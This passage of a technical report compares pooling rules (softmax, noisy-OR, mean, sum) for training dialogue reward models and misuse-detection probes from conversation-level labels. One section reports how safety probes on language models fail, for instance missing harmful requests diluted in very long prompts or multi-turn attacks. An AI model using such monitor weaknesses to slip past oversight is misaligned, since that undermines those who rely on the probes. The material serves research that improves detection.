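which is negative for any turn that scores below half of P. A bad label therefore raises the dangerous turn and lowers the four harmless ones. They call this exactly the desired behaviour under the standard assumption, since it drives scores towards 0 or 1.

A good label lowers the third turn's score but at first raises the scores of the harmless turns, because it pushes every score towards half of P, which is 0.26 here. P is an average of the scores, so it falls as the third turn's score falls, and all five scores eventually approach zero.

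Under exponential softmax, every derivative is positive, so a bad label raises the score of every turn in the conversation, and raises high-scoring turns most. In the sound detection experiment, exponential softmax detected 48.6% of the target segments, more than linear softmax did, but its precision was only 38.2%.

### Long conversations weaken the softmax

Turn scores lie between 0 and 1, so under exponential softmax no turn can have more than e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of another. McFee and colleagues use this to show that, in a bag of m instances, every weight lies between two bounds:

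1 / (1 + e(m − 1)) ≤ w_t ≤ e / (e + m − 1)

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/m, so exponential softmax behaves like the mean in large bags. If one turn scores 1 and the rest score 0, the prediction is 0.40 for a conversation of five turns and 0.027 for one of a hundred, compared with 0.20 and 0.01 for the mean. Even a model that scores every turn perfectly would classify both conversations as good at a cut-off of 0.5, and training on a bad label would raise the scores of harmless turns to bring the prediction closer to the label.

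A lower temperature raises the upper bound to e^(1/α) / (e^(1/α) + m − 1). At α = 0.2, the same perfect scores give a prediction of 0.97 for five turns and 0.60 for a hundred. The same temperature therefore keeps the rule close to the maximum in short conversations but makes it noticeably softer in long ones. To give a single bad turn at least 90% of the weight, α must be at most 0.28 for five turns, 0.15 for a hundred and 0.11 for a thousand. Because the required temperature falls only with the logarithm of the length, developers could easily set it separately for each conversation.

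Computing the weights from log-odds also removes the limit, because log-odds are unbounded. At a temperature of 1, each weight is proportional to the odds p_t/(1 − p_t). In a hundred-turn conversation with one bad turn scored 0.99 and the rest scored 0.01, the bad turn gets 99% of the weight.

McFee and colleagues instead let the network learn the inverse temperature for each kind of sound, along with its other weights. On three sound datasets, this predicted recording labels better than fixed pooling rules did. But the temperature is learned by minimizing the bag loss, which can be very low even when the model has collapsed onto the last prefix, so the temperature that best predicts conversation labels may not give the best turn scores.

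### When the true turn labels minimize the loss

Jia and colleagues proposed the softmax-weighted sum for reasoning steps and proved a consistency theorem for it. Besides the standard assumption, the theorem requires harmless instances to occur often enough in good bags. More precisely, there must be a number M such that, for any set of harmless instances, a bad bag containing one of them is at most M times as probable as a good bag containing one. Under these assumptions, if the temperature is small enough, the true labels are the only turn scores that minimize the expected loss, except on instances with probability zero. The theorem allows instances to depend on one another, so it covers prefixes.

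For prefixes, the condition requires that after any harmless opening, the conversation still has a probability of at least 1/(M + 1) of ending without a bad turn, or about 9% when M = 10. Ordinary conversations probably meet this condition easily. Conversations in which a user keeps attacking the assistant until it gives in could violate it, because harm may be almost inevitable from the first turn. The labels then provide little evidence that the opening was harmless.

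The theorem's upper limit on the temperature depends only on M and the length of the longest bag. For M = 10, the inequalities in the proof hold for temperatures below about 0.14 if no conversation has more than five turns, and below about 0.045 if the longest has a hundred. They never hold at 0.5 or above. A higher temperature may still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Jia and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments, so the theorem does not explain those results.

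The earlier example, in which the assistant goes wrong in the third of five turns, shows why to choose a higher temperature. The table gives the loss for a bad label under three sets of prefix scores.

| Prefix scores | Max | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.90 |
| Correct: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| All bad: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, moving from the collapsed scores to the correct ones reduces the loss by 0.69, so training strongly favors finding the earlier bad prefixes. But marking the two harmless prefixes as bad reduces the loss by another 0.22, and only good conversations with similar openings can counteract that. At α = 0.2, marking the harmless prefixes as bad reduces the loss by almost nothing, but finding the earlier bad ones reduces it by only 0.022. Under max pooling, the loss for the bad label is the same in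 all three rows.

Jia and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the temperature and tested how well each model located the first error in a solution. They scored this with F1, which here combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. As the temperature rose, F1 fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and rose on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-level problems. They attribute the difference to the greater number of errors in solutions to hard problems. Spreading credit helps the model find more of the errors but also makes it flag some correct prefixes.

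The best temperature varied widely with the data. It was 1.0 in the main experiments, 0.2 on a dataset with labels derived from human judgements of each step, and 0.03 on reasoning problems from 14 fields, including law and health. Jia and colleagues chose 1.0 by comparing twenty values on solutions in which people had marked the first error. They needed these marks because labels on final answers could not show which temperature located errors best. A developer of a dialogue reward model would likewise need turn labels for at least a small sample of conversations.

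### Stopping the gradient through the weights

In a softmax-weighted sum, a turn's score affects P both directly and through the weights. The full derivative is

∂P/∂p_t = (w_t/α)(α + p_t − P)

The gradient of the pooled score P with respect to a turn's score is negative when that score is more than α below P. Wang and colleagues welcome the similar sign change in linear softmax because it lowers the scores of harmless turns in bad conversations. Jia and colleagues consider it a danger because, if the model's first guess is wrong, a "bad" label raises the wrong turn's score and may lower the right one's. This effect is strongest at low temperatures. The two views are compatible, since the sign change helps when the highest-scoring turn is the bad one and the low-scoring turns are harmless.

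With prefixes, the second condition often fails, because every prefix after the first bad turn is also bad. For example, when the scores have collapsed to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 and α = 0.2, the derivative for each of the first four prefixes is −0.025. A bad label therefore pushes all four scores further down, including the third and fourth, which should rise. The correct scores have a lower loss, but the gradient points away from them. The theorem identifies the best set of scores but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

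Jia and colleagues therefore use a stop-gradient. The computer calculates the weights as usual but treats them as constants when it works out the gradient, which leaves

∂P/∂p_t = w_t

In the collapsed example, the derivative for each early prefix changes from −0.025 to +0.007. A bad label now pushes these prefixes up slightly, so training can escape the collapse. It also pushes up the two harmless prefixes, so good conversations are still needed to bring those down. In the running example, the third turn's derivative falls from 1.25 to 0.85, and those of the harmless turns change from about −0.06 to between 0.03 and 0.04.

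The stop-gradient leaves P and the loss unchanged, so the same scores still minimize the loss, and it adds almost no computation. In a comparison at α = 0.2 where nothing else differed, it modestly raised the average F1 on four sets of mathematics problems, from 62.46 to 64.31. The gain was about 3 points on OlympiadBench, 2.5 on GSM8K and 1.7 on Omni-MATH, but only 0.16 on MATH.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training has a similar effect on softmax layers inside language models, tending to move nearly all the weight onto a single token. The paper tests this with inputs in which any one token is enough to identify the correct class, so the model has no need to favour one. Changing the favoured token could still easily reverse a small model's prediction, although the effect was weaker in models with more layers and attention heads.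 A conversation with several bad turns is similar, since any one of them is enough to explain the label.

### Softmax and maximum in misuse classifiers

Several AI companies use related pooling rules to detect misuse. Their probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at each token and estimate whether the text is harmful. The instances are tokens rather than turns, so a bag can contain far more of them.

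*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a softmax-weighted loss for training such a probe when the label covers a whole exchange. It computes a loss at every token by comparing the token's score with that label, then averages these losses, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. At a very low temperature, only the highest-scoring token counts, as in max pooling. At a very high temperature, the loss trains every token's score to match the label, with equal weight, whereas pooling the scores would require only their mean to match it.

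Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, provide the closest test so far of how this affects a model that reads the history. Their probe monitors conversations in which an AI agent handles cybersecurity requests. It is a recurrent network, so it carries information forward from earlier messages. They trained one version with a label for each chunk, such as a single request or action, and another with one label for the whole conversation. Both versions used softmax weights with a stop-gradient. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

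| Training labels | Ranking whole conversations | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.863 |
| One per conversation | 0.958 | 0.641 | 0.614 |

The version trained on conversation labels was slightly better at ranking conversations than the version trained on chunk labels, but far worse at locating the harm. The pattern was the same at two other learning rates. Softmax weights and a stop-gradient therefore don't guarantee useful turn scores, even when the model ranks conversations accurately. Chunk labels contain more information, so some gap is likely under any pooling function, and the experiment doesn't show whether the scores concentrated at the end of the conversation.

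In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Google's Gemini models on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request took up only a small part. One probe used attention pooling, which learns its softmax weights separately from the scores. They also replaced the softmax with a maximum, either only after training or during training as well. Another version took the maximum of averages over ten-token windows.

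| Pooling at test time | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Softmax (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Maximum, added after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Maximum, also used in training | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

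Under the softmax, the rest of a long prompt diluted the harmful request, and the probe missed most attacks. When a maximum replaced the softmax after training, the probe no longer missed attacks but flagged almost half of the harmless long prompts, since among hundreds of thousands of tokens at least one is likely to score high by chance. Using the maximum in training as well reduced these false alarms, probably because training then lowered the highest score in each harmless prompt. However, this improvement did not hold for a version with twice as many attention heads, each taking its own maximum, which flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

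Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. A conversation has far fewer turns than a long prompt has tokens, so including long conversations in the training data should be affordable.

The ten-token averages also offer a compromise for dialogue, because a high score at one token no longer determines the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens for the same reason. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes that this method then combines the windows with softmax weights instead of a hard maximum. In a dialogue reward model, each average should stay within a single turn, because averaging across turns would let harmless replies dilute the score of a dangerous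 one.

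## Noisy-OR pooling: turns as independent chances of failure

Noisy-OR pooling treats each turn score as a separate chance that the conversation goes bad. The conversation stays good only if every turn does, so the rule multiplies the chances of that and subtracts the product from 1:

P = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_T)

In the running example, the turns score 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, so P is 0.78, compared with 0.70 under max pooling. The four harmless turns account for the difference. Because they affect P, they also receive some of the gradient, whereas max pooling sends all of it to the third turn. But the developer has to assume that turns fail independently, and accept that a score's effect depends on the length of the conversation.

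### From apple trees to labelled bags

The rule comes from probabilistic models of diagnosis. Judea Pearl described a "noisy OR gate" in 1986. Henrion's 1980s paper *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* explains that the rule makes two assumptions. Each cause that is present has some probability of producing the effect on its own, and that probability does not depend on which other causes are present. An expert describing n yes-or-no causes then has to supply n probabilities instead of 2ⁿ.

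Henrion tried this with a plant pathologist who treats apple trees. Late-season growth leaves a tree vulnerable to cold, and can follow late pruning, late fertilizing or a warm autumn. The pathologist estimated the probability of such growth as 0.1 when none of these had happened, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after late pruning alone. Given those three numbers, the gate predicts 0.91 after both a warm autumn and late pruning, close to the 0.9 the pathologist had estimated.

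*A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning* (Maron and Lozano-Pérez, 1998) applied the noisy-OR gate to labelled bags of instances. The method searches for a point in feature space that is close to at least one instance in every positive bag and far from every instance in the negative bags. An instance at distance d from the point counts as a match with probability e^(−d²), and noisy-OR combines these probabilities within each bag. Maron and Lozano-Pérez tested the method on five positive and five negative bags, each with 50 points scattered at random over a 100 × 100 square. A bag was positive if any of its points fell in a 5 × 5 square in the middle. Adding the density of points from positive bags and subtracting that of points from negative bags gave no clear peak, but the highest peak under noisy-OR lay inside the small square.

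A dialogue reward model replaces the distance with a neural network. Its turn score can then reflect uncertainty about both whether the turn is bad and whether a bad turn is enough to spoil the conversation. If a turn has a 0.9 chance of being rude and half of all users would mark a conversation down for rudeness, its noisy-OR score should be 0.45. The score equals the probability that the turn is bad only when one bad turn always determines the label, as the standard assumption requires.

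### Causes outside the turns, and harm that raters miss

The pathologist's figure of 0.1 for a tree with none of the three causes is a leak. The plain gate gives zero in that case, so Henrion adds a base rate p_0 for all the causes that the model leaves out:

P = 1 − (1 − p_0) × (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_T)

A user may mark a conversation as bad even when no turn failed, because the service was slow or a correct answer about a refund was unwelcome. A leak term accounts for this by giving the probability of a bad label when no turn failed. Suppose a conversation is labeled bad and the model gives each of its five turns a failure probability of 0.01. Without a leak, the predicted probability of a bad label is 0.05, and training strongly raises the failure probabilities of five harmless turns. A leak of 0.1 raises the prediction to 0.14 and reduces the training signal on each turn by about 70%,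 because the leak is now the most likely explanation for the label.

*Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) uses a leaky noisy-OR in a neural network that predicts lung cancer from scans. The label records whether the patient was diagnosed with cancer within a year, and the instances are the five most suspicious nodules in the scan. The leak accounts for cancers that none of these nodules can explain. The system came first among 1,972 teams in a public competition, which is good evidence that its predictions about patients are accurate, but not that its scores for single nodules are.

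A leak accounts for bad labels on conversations with no bad turn. Raters also give good labels to conversations with a bad turn they overlooked, and Pearl's gate can account for this too. Srinivas's *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* describes the gate as an ordinary "or" with unreliable wires, each of which has an inhibitor probability of failing to carry its signal. If raters notice 80% of bad turns, the inhibitor probability is 0.2, and each factor in the product becomes 1 − 0.8p_t.

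The change matters most for turns the model is confident are failures. Under plain noisy-OR, a good label pushes a turn's score down in proportion to that score, so a turn scored 0.95 gets a push of 0.95. With the inhibitor, the push is 0.16, because an oversight by the rater is now the more plausible explanation for the label. The developer needs to estimate the miss rate, for example by having some conversations reread more slowly.

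### How each label moves the turn scores

A network usually computes a logit s_t for each turn, which can be any number, and then squashes it into a score between 0 and 1 with p_t = σ(s_t). The gradient with respect to the logit shows how hard a label pushes on a turn. It takes three steps to derive:

- Raising one score changes P by the product of the other factors, so ∂P/∂p_t = (1 − P)/(1 − p_t).
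- The slope of the squashing function is ∂p_t/∂s_t = p_t(1 − p_t), so ∂P/∂s_t = p_t(1 − P).
- The bag loss has ∂L/∂P = 1/(1 − P) for a good label and −1/P for a bad one.

Multiplying gives

good label: ∂L/∂s_t = p_t

bad label: ∂L/∂s_t = −p_t(1 − P)/P

Viola, Platt and Zhang (2005), in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, derived the same two expressions for a system that finds people in images of conference rooms. They point out that the first is what ordinary training would give if every instance had its own negative label. This is because log(1 − P) is the sum of the terms log(1 − p_t), so the loss for a good conversation splits into a separate loss for each turn. A reward that adds up over turns could be based on the same sum.

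The table shows the push (the negative gradient) on each logit in the running example. The last column shows the push if a developer copies the bad label to every turn.

| Turn score | Good label, noisy-OR | Good label, max | Bad label, noisy-OR | Bad label, max | Bad label, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.90 |
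| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.95 |

Copying the conversation's label to every turn gives the largest updates to the turns that look most harmless. Noisy-OR instead updates each turn in proportion to its current score, so the third turn's update is fourteen times as large as the first's.

This happens because the gradient for a bad label equals p_t − p_t/P. If the turns are independent, p_t/P is the probability that turn t is bad given that the conversation is bad. Training therefore moves each turn's score towards this probability, as if the turns had been labelled 0.06, 0.13, 0.90, 0.13 and 0.06 in this example. These estimated labels are computed from the scores, so they improve as the scores improve.

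Because noisy-OR shares blame among turns, it is less sensitive than max pooling to poor initial scores. If a harmless turn starts with a failure probability of 0.51 and a dangerous one with 0.50, noisy-OR blames them almost equally, and the model has to learn the difference from good conversations.

The blame shrinks as P approaches 1. If the third turn's score rises to 0.99, the estimated label for the second turn drops to 0.101, just above its score of 0.10. Statisticians call this explaining away, because one sufficient cause makes the others unnecessary. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) describes it as competition between unlikely causes, which lets a model select the smallest set that explains the evidence. Liao and colleagues wanted this behaviour so that one highly suspicious nodule could account for a diagnosis. It is less desirable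 in a reward model when a conversation has two bad turns. If the fifth turn of the example is also dangerous and scores 0.60, a bad label pushes it up by only 0.06. Max pooling would not push it up at all, but the noisy-OR push shrinks further as the third turn's score rises.

Viola and colleagues used noisy-OR to train a useful detector of single instances. Each positive bag held the image windows around one person's head, and windows that overlapped no head formed the negative bags. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector found nearly 15% more people than one trained on separately labelled windows. Their bags were unusually easy because every window in a positive bag was already in roughly the right place, whereas most turns in a harmful conversation may have nothing to do with the harm.

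### Why length changes what a score means

If twenty turns each score 0.05, P is 0.64. No single turn looks suspicious, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the model classifies the conversation as bad. The table shows the score each turn would need to produce a given P if all turns scored the same.

| Turns | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.11 |
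| 100 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

When the twenty-turn conversation has a good label, each turn gets a push of −0.05, the same as in a five-turn conversation. With four times as many turns, the total push is −1.00 instead of −0.25. Under max pooling, the total would be −0.05 at either length. Long good conversations therefore strongly influence the network's shared weights and drive the scores of ordinary turns towards zero. This is mostly right for harm, unless raters missed a bad turn.

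Bad labels have the opposite problem. The loss can be the same whether the model identifies the bad turn or gives every turn a low probability of failure. One turn at 0.90 and nineteen at zero give P = 0.90 and a loss of 0.10, and so do twenty turns at 0.11. With all twenty at 0.11, the gradient on each turn's logit has a magnitude of only 0.012, so a bad label does little to change the scores.

Good conversations limit this spreading. A turn scored 0.11 in a good conversation gets a push of −0.11, about nine times as strong as the upward push in a bad one, so turns that occur equally often in both cannot keep that score. The spread can survive only if something marks all twenty turns as part of a bad conversation. A model that reads each turn alone will seldom find such a mark, but one that reads prefixes may find it in the user's opening message, such as a question about mixing two drugs,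 because every later prefix contains that message.

Length also matters at the start of training. If an untrained network scores every turn about 0.5, P for twenty turns is 0.999999, so bad labels have almost no effect while good labels push every turn's score down hard. The developer can avoid this by setting the network's initial scores to about 0.03, which puts P near 0.5, but a single setting will not suit every length. *Multiple Instance Boosting for Face Recognition in Videos* raises this objection to the method of Viola and colleagues, saying that it implicitly assumes bags are similar in size and not too big.

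### One misunderstanding, several bad turns

Noisy-OR assumes that the model's uncertainty about each turn is independent of its uncertainty about the others. If the model classifies every turn correctly and with certainty, every score is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the right label even when the turns are closely related. The assumption fails when the model is uncertain about several turns for the same reason.

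Suppose a parent asks about a medicine, and the assistant may have missed that the patient is a baby. If it did, its next three answers are all dangerous, and if it didn't, all three are fine. Judging from the text, there is a 30% chance that it did. The correct score for each answer and the correct prediction for the conversation are then both 0.30, but noisy-OR predicts 0.66 because it treats the three answers as independent risks. If 30% of such conversations have a bad label, the loss is smallest when the prediction P is 0.30, which requires the three scores to average about 0.11. Training therefore pushes the model to understate the danger of these answers by almost two-thirds. Max pooling would predict 0.30 from the correct scores, so training would not shift them.

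*TRACE* (2026), which studies how models can stay safe over many turns, bounds the probability of at least one unsafe turn by the sum of the turns' probabilities. This bound holds even if turns are not independent. The probability is also at least as high as the largest turn probability. In the example, the upper limit is 0.90 and the lower limit is 0.30. The maximum is exact if the other failures occur only when the most likely one does, noisy-OR is exact if turns fail independently, and the sum is exact if no two turns can fail together. Misunderstandings tend to persist in dialogue, so the true value probably lies between the maximum and noisy-OR. Developers can check this by labeling the turns in a small sample of conversations. If the turn scores match how often turns are bad but P is higher than the share of conversations that are bad, the failures are clustering.

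Henrion advises treating a failure of independence as a sign of a hidden variable. The apple model at first linked cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region directly to the same weather records, but the two were not independent given those records. Adding a variable for the actual cold damage in the region, which nobody observed directly, solved the problem. In the medical example, the hidden variable is the misunderstanding. A reward model could score it once and then score the three answers under each possibility, although someone would have to define the variable or find a way to learn it.

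Another repair is to redefine the turn score p_t as the chance that turn t is bad *given that every earlier turn was good*. The noisy-OR formula is then exact even if the turns are not independent, because by the product rule of probability, the chance that all turns are good is the product of the terms 1 − p_t. The correct scores in the example become 0.30, 0 and 0, since a good first answer means there was no misunderstanding. These scores locate the first bad turn but not the bad turns that follow from it. The bag loss does not enforce this reading either, because three scores of 0.11 also give a P of about 0.30.

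When each prefix is scored for whether anything has gone wrong so far, the scores are as dependent as they can be, because every prefix after the first bad turn is also bad. If the model wrongly gives a score of 0.90 from the third of twenty turns to the end, the loss for a good label is 41 under noisy-OR, compared with 2.3 under max pooling. Noisy-OR is therefore a poor match for such scores, but it suits a model that uses the history to score only the latest turn.

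The independence assumption can also fail when turns interact. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* argues that a session is more than a series of independent decisions, because acceptable turns can become unsafe in combination. Noisy-OR lets small risks add up, but five turns at 0.10 each give P = 0.41 whether they are parts of one dangerous plan or five unrelated questions. The paper's monitors compute each turn's signals from the session history, so the scores already reflect the interaction when they are combined.

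Noisy-OR also cannot represent a turn that undoes harm, because adding a turn never lowers P. Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker report in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* that careless use of noisy-OR can substantially worsen a model's performance when causes cancel one another. They designed a replacement for such cases and give an example from pharmacology. An assistant's correction of its own mistake would be such a case if raters judge how the conversation ended.

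### Max against noisy-OR on speech and sound

*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018), the best-known direct test of the two rules, trained networks on two audio tasks. In the first, each bag was a spoken utterance from a 206-hour training set, labelled only with which of 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, it contained. The network had to score every phoneme in every frame, a brief slice of the audio. In the second, each bag was a ten-second YouTube clip, labelled with which of 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds it contained.

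| Task | Max | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the phonemes in order, error rate | 40.7% | 91.5% |
| Naming the sounds in a clip, F1 | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Locating the sounds, F1 at the best thresholds | 45.8% | 40.9% |
| Locating the sounds, error rate at the best thresholds | 75.7% | 83.5% |

For comparison, a speech system that learned from the phonemes in their correct order had an error rate of 14.9%. The noisy-OR network left most frames blank.

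Both effects of length appear in the noisy-OR network's scores. One phoneme had a score of about 0.02 throughout an utterance of 130 frames, which gives P = 0.93, so the network predicted the label correctly without detecting the phoneme in any frame. Noisy-OR also penalizes false alarms too heavily when they span several frames. The max network wrongly detected a "th" sound with a score above 0.999 in seven consecutive frames, for a loss of about 15.5. Under noisy-OR, the same mistake would have produced a loss of at least 48, because the rule treats the seven frames of one sound as seven independent errors. The noisy-OR network gave that sound only a small peak.

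Noisy-OR failed less badly on the second task. The two networks named the sounds in a clip equally well, so measuring a reward model's accuracy on whole conversations might not expose the problem either. The noisy-OR scores for single frames rose and fell in roughly the right places but were far too low. Fitting thresholds to the test set recovered much of the performance, though max pooling still led by five points of F1 when its thresholds were fitted the same way. The training settings may also explain part of the difference on speech, since the noisy-OR network needed a learning rate 10,000 times as high and much tighter limits on its gradients.

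These results show a risk for long bags of near-identical instances, but most conversations are not like that. A score of 0.02 on each of five turns gives P = 0.10, which is too low to explain a bad label. Answers in a conversation also differ from each other much more than neighbouring frames do. The closest parallel is the prefixes of a long conversation, because each repeats almost all of the previous one.

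Wang and colleagues left noisy-OR out of their later comparison of five pooling functions, on the grounds that it does not work for locating sounds. That comparison favoured linear softmax. *Power pooling* (2020) then improved on linear softmax on two public datasets with a rule that adapts to sounds of different durations.

Jia and colleagues did not test noisy-OR as a pooling rule for training, but they used its product to rank finished solutions to math problems. They multiplied the step scores of each candidate and picked the one with the highest product. With 8 to 64 candidates per problem from each of three language models, this found a correct answer 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 50.2% for a majority vote. Ranking only requires the candidates to be in the right order, so counting one doubt several times does less harm here than in training.

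For long conversations, one compromise is to pool only the five highest turn scores, much as the lung scan system applied noisy-OR to five nodules however many the scan contained. Twenty turns at 0.11 would then give P = 0.44 instead of 0.90, so a bad label would still train the reward model to score at least one turn higher. The other fifteen turns would receive no gradient from that conversation, as under max pooling. Liao and colleagues also chose their five nodules with a separate detector trained on hand-marked nodules, so a reward model that selects turns by its own scores would be more exposed to early mistakes.

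## Mean and sum pooling: every turn counts equally

Mean pooling predicts that a conversation is as bad as its average turn. Sum pooling adds the turns up:

mean: P = (p_1 + … + p_T) / T

sum: R = r_1 + … + r_T

The mean of scores between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability of a bad label. A sum can exceed 1, as when two turns scored 0.70 add up to 1.40, so it can't serve as a probability. Developers instead use sums for ratings, with a turn reward r_t that can be any number. Ratings reverse this report's usual convention, so a high R means a good conversation and a high r_t means a good turn.

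Both rules assume that a turn's effect does not depend on the other turns, that every turn counts equally, and that a good turn fully offsets a bad one. In the running example, if the third turn rose from 0.70 to 0.80 and the second fell from 0.10 to 0, P would stay at 0.20. Letting turns offset each other is wrong for a prohibition but more reasonable for a rating of how clear or pleasant a conversation was.

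Mean and sum pooling are equivalent if all conversations have the same number of turns, T, because the sum is then always T times the mean. When lengths vary, a sum implies that twice as many equally good turns should earn twice the rating, but most rating scales have a maximum. A rating of 80 out of 100 comes to 1 point per turn over 80 turns and 0.5 over 160. The same answer should therefore get half the reward in the longer conversation, but a model given only the history so far has no way to determine the final length. A mean avoids this problem, but each turn's influence shrinks to 1/T. The better choice depends on whether raters report something that adds up over a conversation, such as minutes saved by the assistant, or something that doesn't, such as pleasantness.

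### Labels that give the share of bad turns

Mean pooling is exactly right when the label is the share of turns that are bad. Researchers call this problem learning from label proportions. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) defines the label of a bag of k instances as

α = (y_1 + … + y_k) / k

where each y is an instance's hidden label, 0 or 1. The learner sees α but none of the y values, so, as *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) explains, it can only try to reduce its error on the proportions. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026) describes a common method, proportion matching, which averages the instance predictions in each bag and trains the average to match α. This is mean pooling under another name.

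A proportion contains far more information than a yes-or-no label. If a rater reports that one of five turns was bad, only 5 of the 32 possible patterns of good and bad turns remain, whereas a bad label under the standard assumption leaves 31.

The model still has to learn which answer was wrong, which is possible only because the share of bad turns differs between conversations. If the share were 0.2 in every conversation, a model that scored every turn 0.2 would fit the labels perfectly. Learning is harder with long conversations because the share varies less between them. If each turn independently had a 15% chance of being bad, the share would typically vary by about 8 percentage points between twenty-turn conversations, but by less than 4 between hundred-turn ones.

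However, most raters give the whole conversation a single mark instead of counting bad turns. Mean pooling treats a yes-or-no mark as a proportion of 1 or 0, so a bad label is treated as if every turn were bad.

### Ratings as sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to maximize its return, which is usually the sum of its rewards. Sum pooling also adds up the turn rewards. If their sum equals the predicted rating, a policy that maximizes that sum also maximizes the predicted rating.

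A sum is also less restrictive than it looks when the reward model reads prefixes. Let V_t be the model's prediction, after turn t, of the final rating, and let V_0 be its prediction before the conversation starts. If each turn's reward is the change in the prediction, r_t = V_t − V_(t−1), the intermediate predictions cancel:

r_1 + … + r_T = V_T − V_0

Suppose the predicted rating starts at 70, then goes to 72, 74, 40, 42 and 45. The turn rewards are +2, +2, −34, +2 and +3, which add up to −25, the change from 70 to 45. Rewards of this kind can fit any rating, even when a single terrible turn determines it, because each reward depends on the turns before it.

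RUDDER, a method for redistributing delayed rewards, uses such differences, so its rewards can only be as good as the predictions they come from. When Lee and colleagues tried it on their recorded conversations, its rewards predicted the ratings with a mean squared error of 285.7, compared with 245.5 for predicting the average rating for every conversation.

### How innocent turns get bad scores

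Under mean pooling, every turn score has the same effect on P:

∂P/∂p_t = 1/T

Multiplying by the gradient of the bag loss gives

bad label: ∂L/∂p_t = −1/(T × P) = −1/(p_1 + … + p_T)

good label: ∂L/∂p_t = 1/(T × (1 − P)) = 1/(T − (p_1 + … + p_T))

The five scores in the running example add up to 1, so a bad label gives each of them a gradient of −1, which raises the scores of the harmless turns as much as the score of the dangerous one. A good label gives each a gradient of 0.25, which lowers all five scores.

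The sigmoid that converts a network's output (the logit) into a score makes the updates less equal, because it is steepest at scores near 0.5. When the label is bad, the push on the logit is +0.21 for the dangerous turn, +0.09 for each turn scored 0.10 and +0.05 for each turn scored 0.05. Noisy-OR pushes the dangerous turn about as hard as this, but the harmless turns less than a third as hard.

Even if the model identifies the dangerous turn, training still raises the scores of harmless turns, such as greetings and correct answers, because they occurred in a bad conversation. If the model scored every turn correctly, with 1 for the third turn and 0 for the rest, the scores would still add up to 1 and the gradient on each would still be −1. To predict "bad" with a probability of 0.9, the model needs an average turn score of 0.9, so even with the dangerous turn at 1.0, the four harmless turns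 would have to average 0.875. In a twenty-turn conversation with one dangerous turn, the nineteen harmless ones would have to average about 0.89.

Good conversations only partly counteract this. Suppose half of all conversations are bad, and good and bad ones are identical except for one turn, which is dangerous in the bad ones and safe in the good ones. The loss is smallest when the dangerous turn scores 1, the safe one scores 0 and all the shared turns score 0.5, however long the conversations are. These scores rank the turns correctly, but a developer who read them as probabilities would conclude that half of all greetings are harmful. The error is smaller when bad conversations are rare. If they make up 10% of the data, the shared turns in twenty-turn conversations score about 0.06.

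Harmless turns that occur mostly in bad conversations get worse scores. An assistant apologizes more often when it has made a mistake, so bad labels often raise the badness scores of apologies and good labels rarely lower them. Training on those scores would teach the assistant not to apologize.

The sound detection experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the same bias toward false alarms. The table compares mean pooling with two other rules on one-second audio segments.

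| Pooling function | Target segments detected | Detections that were correct | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 27.7% | 49.0% | 1,253 |
| Linear softmax | 42.0% | 45.6% | 2,187 |
| Mean | 48.5% | 36.0% | 3,758 |

Mean pooling found many more of the sounds than max pooling did, but it also made three times as many false detections. It was still the best of the five rules tested at naming the sounds in a whole recording, with an F1 of 50.0% against 45.3% for max pooling, so accuracy on whole recordings would not have revealed the false detections.

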